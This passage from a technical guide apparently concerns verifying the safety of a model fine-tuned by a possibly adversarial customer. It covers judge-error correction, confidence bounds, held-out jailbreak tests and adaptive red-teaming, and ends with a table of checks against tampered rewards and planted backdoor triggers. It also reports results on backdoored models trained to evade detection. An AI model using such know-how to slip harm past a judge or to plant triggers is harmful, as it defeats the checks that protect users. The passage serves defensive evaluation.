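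People should label a sample of the finished model's responses to measure the judge's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for them. If the judge flags a share $\mathrm{TPR}$ of harmful responses and a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of harmless ones, a model with a true harm rate of $\alpha$ will have a flagged share of

$$\mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

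Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 5% of all responses are harmful, the judge flags 5.9% of them all. The pass mark must be lower than 5.9% to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 judged responses and human labels for 100 harmful and 400 harmless responses, the formula that Feng and colleagues derive gives a pass mark of about 4.7%.

The same data can't show that a model meets a limit of 0.5%. To pass, a model could have at most about 1.2% of its responses flagged, but the judge would flag about 2% even if the model were perfectly harmless. The defender would need a judge with fewer false alarms or many more human labels. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures.

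The human-labelled responses must come from the finished model because an adversarial reward can steer the policy towards harm that the judge misses. If 10% of the finished model's responses are harmful and the judge catches only 20% of those, it flags 3.8% of all responses, including false positives, and the model passes. The defender should therefore have people check some responses that the judge considers safe. If they find no harm in 300 randomly chosen ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful share of such responses is about 1%.

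The defender should next test the model on prompts that the attacker didn't choose and can't see. These should cover dangerous topics missing from the customer's data, and include rephrased requests and attempts to get around refusals. The test should use the same system prompt, sampling settings and tools as the released model, and score whole conversations if users will have multi-turn conversations with it. The defender can also replay the customer's training prompts, but should report those results separately so that innocent prompts don't dilute the main results.

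If a model rarely gives harmful responses, random sampling may miss them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* steers generation towards harmful output to find a tighter lower bound on the probability of harm. This can prove that a model exceeds the allowed limit, but finding no harmful output doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Release tests should report results by category as well as on average, because an average can hide large differences. *Lumos* (2025) estimated how often Qwen3-4B responded safely to random jailbreak versions of ten prompts, using 50 samples for each. The lower and upper limits on the safe-response rate averaged 52% and 76% across the prompts. But the upper limit was 21% for three prompts, and the lower limit was above 75% for six others.

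Testing each harm category separately takes more prompts than testing the overall rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to 299 prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its overall rate of harmful responses is below 1%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% in all 14 BeaverTails harm categories at once, we need 561 prompts per category, or 7,854 in total, again with no harmful responses.

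Finally, a separate team should attack the whole training system. The team should act as the customer and know how the defence works, including the budget, the reward limit and the cost model, but not the final test prompts. It should also adapt its attacks to the defence, as the adaptive attacker did in the tests of Bait. The defender should judge the system by the most harmful model the team produces. If 20 attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 14%. That limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way, and a real attacker may think of something the team didn't.

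Trying to avoid detection can also weaken an attack. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to behave like the original model on ordinary prompts. In these models, triggers meant to stop refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% in similar models without this training. Triggers that made responses more negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model whose general ability collapsed.

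Tests of the finished model can't show whether the defender controlled the training process. The table lists a check for each assumption about control.

| Assumption | How to check it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The reward stays within a known range | Submit extreme scores in a trial run and inspect the values used in the update | Scores outside the range reach the update, or the multiplier stays at its cap while the cost is over budget |
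| The attacker can't alter the cost signal | Rescore stored responses with a protected copy of the cost model, and have trusted people relabel a sample from each category | The scores differ, or one kind of harm has unusually low costs |
| The attacker can't dilute or narrow the prompts | Compare harm on the customer's prompts, the defender's prompts and each category | The overall average is low, but one category has a high rate or no prompts |
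| The rollouts come from the policy | Recalculate the probabilities of logged responses with saved checkpoints | The checkpoint gives many of the responses almost no probability |
| The loss and multiplier code is correct | Compare the code with a reviewed copy, and run it on a small problem with a known solution | The multiplier stays at zero while the cost is over budget, or a higher multiplier produces more harm |
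| The reference model is safe | Run the full test on it before training | Harm is already above the limit, or a backdoor survives from an earlier stage |
| The released weights are the tested ones, and only the defender can change them | Compare cryptographic hashes before and after the test, and review who has downloaded the weights | The hashes differ, or a copy exists outside the defender's control |
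| The attacker can't influence the judge or see the test prompts | Review access records, and have trusted people label responses that the judge considers safe | People find harm that the judge missed, or the model does much better on old test prompts than on new ones |
| Nobody has planted a secret trigger | Replay all stored training prompts and run a backdoor scanner; neither can rule out a trigger | Harm appears on a small group of similar prompts, or there is no sign until someone uses the trigger |
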